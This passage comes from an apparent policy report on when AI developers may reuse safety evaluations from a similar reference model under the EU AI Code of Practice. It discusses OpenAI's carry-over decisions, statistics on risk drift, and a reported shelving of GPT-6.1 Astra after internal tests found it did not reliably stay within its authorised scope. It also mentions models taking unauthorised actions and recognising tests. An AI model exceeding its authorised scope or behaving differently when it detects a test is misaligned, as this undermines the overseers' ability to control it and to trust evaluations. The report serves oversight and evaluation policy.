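1. R is acceptably safe in its present use.
2. T resembles R in certain respects.
3. Those respects largely determine how safe a model is in that use.
4. T will have the same use.
5. T is therefore probably acceptably safe.

The second premise usually gets the most evidence, because scores and architectures are easy to compare. The third is harder to support. If more agentic training makes models overstep, a T with the same scores as R but twice the agentic training differs from R in a way that affects the behaviour. So a laboratory needs to know something about what causes the behaviour before it can decide which similarities to check. If it used a poor reference system to estimate those causes, it may have concluded that agentic training is harmless and left it out of the comparison.

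The first premise can fail too. Lee and colleagues observe that AI systems are often compared with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Showing that T is no worse than such a baseline doesn't show that either is safe. The Code has a version of this weakness because it accepts models sold before July 2025 as references even if they haven't completed its full assessment. The condition about other reasonable grounds for concern offers some protection, as does people's experience of using those models since then.

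The fourth premise is easy to overlook when a developer offers one model in several ways. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticises evaluations for focusing on standard public access and giving less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as programmes for trusted users. If R's good record depends on filters that block dangerous requests, it is weak evidence about a version of T that trusted users can run with fewer filters. Scale also matters, because a harmful act that occurs in one run per million will happen on average once a day at a million daily runs and ten times a day at ten million.

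A good analogy therefore lists the differences between the systems and gives a reason why each is harmless. The laboratory can then test T where these reasons are weakest. If R and T differ mainly in agentic training, for example, a small random sample of long tasks is more useful than another set of science questions.

### What OpenAI retested and what it assumed

The two OpenAI decisions described at the start of this report both carried over results, but they relied on different assumptions. OpenAI made both decisions under its own safety procedures, and it is not publicly known whether the company also invoked the EU rule.

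For GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI assumed that more parallel computation would leave GPT-5.5's safety results about the same, except in the areas that it retested. The two systems share the same underlying model, which is a much stronger basis for this assumption than a common developer. But the extra computation can still change how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a setting makes eight independent attempts and delivers the best one. A model that solves a dangerous task in 20% of single attempts would then have an 83% chance of solving it at least once. If 1% of single attempts include an unauthorised action, the chance that at least one of the eight does is 7.7%. Samwald and colleagues say that an increase in computation during use can require a provider to update its report.

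OpenAI ran the High-level biological and chemical tests on GPT-6 Luna. Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI assumed that it would also stay below the Critical thresholds. This inference is close to the EU's condition on scores, and it is a reasonable use of a reference because it concerns an upper limit on capability. It would fail if the Critical tests depended on a skill that Luna had but the High tests barely measured.

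OpenAI didn't carry over Sol's propensities in the same way. It ran the message-board test on Luna itself, which behaved much better than Sol.

If Mahajan is right that GPT-5.4 Pro had no safety evaluation of its own, it is the weakest of these cases, because readers can at least challenge results carried over from a reference system when the assumptions are stated.

### The successor that OpenAI did not release

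OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the October release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

It would have been a mistake to predict GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour from GPT-6 Astra's message-board test alone. GPT-6 Astra had a clean record in that test, and the two models share a lineage, so a laboratory could have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to behave well too. It would have had less reason to expect this after considering AISI's simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem may therefore be partly inherited.

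The case shows that a model's lineage doesn't guarantee how it will behave. It doesn't show how often predictions from lineage are wrong, because that would require counting all the successors that resembled their predecessors, and those are seldom reported. It supports the EU's decision to keep internal tests for every model, since internal tests found the problem. We don't know whether outside evaluators would have found it sooner or found more.

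### What reuse saves

A full evaluation takes experts' time as well as computing time. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most of them. If a provider releases a flagship and three smaller models, evaluating each model separately for the four named risks would take 16 outside evaluations, or 320 working days at 20 days each. If the smaller models qualify as similar to the flagship for every risk, four evaluations and 80 days are enough. The outside teams could spend the other 240 days on risks that nobody has tested, which would probably improve safety more than repeating the same tests on weaker models.

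However, the Code doesn't require anyone to use the time that way. Skipping outside evaluators also removes a check on faults that affect R's and T's results equally, such as a test that both models recognise. An independent team using a different test is more likely to notice such a fault. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes the AI Office's plan to score evaluators on their expertise and independence, but this will not help with models that outside evaluators never test.

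Records of actual use can provide some of the missing evidence. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office and signatories discussed in July 2026 how these records could complement tests before release. But they become available only once people are using the model.

### Five small steps

A single comparison may be harmless when a series of them is not. Suppose R took unauthorised actions in 2% of runs in its last full test, and the laboratory accepts any successor whose rate is at most two points worse than its predecessor's. After five successors that each use the whole allowance, the rate is

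2% + 5 × 2 = 12%,

or six times R's rate, although every model was "similar" to the one before.

Testing every model may not reveal the trend if the laboratory compares each one only with its predecessor. The table assumes 400 independent runs per model and gives each rise as a multiple of its standard error. A rise normally has to be about two standard errors to be statistically significant.

| Model | True rate (%) | Rise since previous model | Rise since R |
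|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Second | 6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Third | 8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Fourth | 10 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Fifth | 12 | 0.9 | 5.7 |

No single step would typically be significant, but comparing the second successor with R would typically reveal the problem. The laboratory can do this without extra runs if it has R's old results and the test hasn't changed.

Five steps in the same direction are a bad case. If each step were equally likely to improve or worsen the rate by two points, and the starting rate were high enough to allow the improvements, the typical change after five steps would be √5 × 2, or about 4.5 points. But developers have some reason to fear that the steps will go in the same direction. If each generation gets more agentic training, and such training encourages overstepping, the changes will tend to add up.

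R also becomes less informative about which situations cause failures. If each model's failure pattern correlates with its predecessor's at 0.9, and each generation's changes are unrelated to the earlier ones, the fifth successor's pattern correlates with R's at 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

It is unclear whether the EU rule permits such a chain. A reference released since July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. A provider could argue that a "similar" model has done so because it completed everything the Code required of it. But the Code describes the skipped duties as exempted or reduced parts of the full assessment, which suggests that a model that skipped them hasn't completed the assessment and can't serve as a reference. The second reading is safer because every new model would need a reference that had completed the full assessment.

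A laboratory can adopt that reading without waiting for guidance. It can compare every successor with the last fully tested model and apply the two-point allowance to the total change, in which case the second successor in the table would need a full test. A change in behaviour is a better trigger for that test than a new version number, since a minor update can change how a model behaves and a major one may not. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.
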